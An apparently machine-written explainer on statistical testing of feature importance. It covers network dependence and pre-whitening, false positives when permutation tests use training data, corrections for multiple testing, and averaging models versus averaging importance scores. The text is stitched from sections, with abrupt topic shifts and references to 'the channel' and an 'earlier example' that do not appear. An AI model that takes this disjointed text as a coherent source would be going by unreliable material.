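Networks made of many separate pieces, such as molecules, are easy to handle because the analyst can treat each piece as an independent unit. A single connected network is much harder. Dong, Zigler and Lee (2025) explain in *Disentangling network dependence among multiple variables* that a longer time series contains more pairs of distant, nearly independent days, whereas adding people to a network can create new links and shorten the paths between those already in it. Dependence also need not fade with distance, since two people with many friends in common may resemble each other more than two direct friends do. In a simulated network of ten nodes, nearly all connected pairs were correlated after two rounds of influence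 between neighbours.

Dong and colleagues adapt pre-whitening, a method from time-series analysis. The analyst estimates V, a matrix of the dependence between every pair of nodes, and multiplies each variable by V^(−1/2), which removes the dependence if V is correct. In their simulations, this reduced spurious associations when its assumptions about how influence spreads were right, but it was sensitive to errors in them. Because a trained model was fitted to unwhitened inputs, an analyst testing a fixed model would have to whiten its predictions and the labels instead of the channel.

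### Why training data give false positives

Exchangeability also fails on the model's training data, because the model was fitted to the original pairing of inputs and labels. A model that has memorised its training labels has a loss of zero on them, so no shuffle can lower it. If the model used a column of random numbers to tell the examples apart, shuffling that column would raise the loss, and a test with 99 shuffles would give a p-value of 0.01.

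Milder overfitting has the same effect. Hooker and colleagues proved that, in linear models, permuting a pure-noise input raises training error unless its fitted coefficient is exactly zero. On new data, the expected rise for independent noise is zero.

Ewald and colleagues recommend cross-validation or bootstrapping when there are too few examples for a separate test set. The split also has to account for dependence between examples. If scans of the same patient appear in both the training and test sets, a model can still benefit from memorising that patient.

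### Many channels, many tests

An analyst who tests 20 irrelevant channels independently at a 5% threshold has a 64% chance of at least one false positive. *xplainfi* offers two kinds of correction. Holm's method limits the chance of any false positive and suits studies meant to confirm a finding. Other methods control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the significant results. This is often enough for exploration. Watson and Wright controlled this rate at 5% when they tested 2,609 groups of genes in breast tumour samples, and found 660 significant groups. If the method's assumptions hold, about 33 of these would be false positives.

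Correcting for multiple tests also increases the number of shuffles needed. The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. For three channels, this gives a threshold of 0.0167, which takes at least 59 shuffles to reach. For 30,000 genes, it takes at least 599,999. Each combination of channels tested counts as another test.

### Average the scores or average the models?

An analyst who has trained several models can average their scores, or average their predictions and score the combined model. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* favours the second approach for estimating how much a feature matters in the data. For the drop-and-retrain score, the largest error is the excess loss of the model without the feature minus that of the model with it, where excess loss means the loss beyond that of the best possible model. Averaging scores doesn't reduce this error, but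 averaging predictions does, because the models' individual mistakes partly cancel. With M models whose predictions correlate at r, the error shrinks by a factor of

r + (1 − r)/M

For ten models with a correlation of 0.5, that factor is 0.55.

The researchers tried this on 46,382 people in the UK Biobank, a large health database, predicting body mass index from 50 blood proteins. A combination of ten models had an R² of 0.62, compared with an average of 0.54 for single models. Scoring the combined model highlighted IGFBP-1 and IGFBP-2, two proteins with known links to insulin and body fat. When they instead averaged the scores of the individual models, the error bars largely overlapped zero.

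The theory predicts little difference for permutation scores, because the same model makes both sets of predictions and its excess loss cancels out. The cancellation is exact for a linear model with independent inputs. If the outcome is x₁ + e and x₁ has variance 1, the model c·x₁ has a permutation score of 2c. Models with c = 0.5 and c = 1.5 have scores of 1 and 3, which average to 2, and the model that averages their predictions also has a score of 2.

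When inputs are strongly correlated, the excess loss on shuffled data differs from that on real data, so the two approaches give different scores. In the earlier example, the inputs have a correlation of 0.9 and the outcome is x₁ + x₂ + e. Permuting x₁ raises the loss of 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ by 0.55 and that of 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ by 4.35, for an average score of 2.45. The average of the two models is x₁ + x₂, the correct formula, and its score is 2.

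The combined model still differs from each of its members. If a bank uses only the second of these two models, whose reliance on x₁ is 4.35, an auditor would have to score that model alone.
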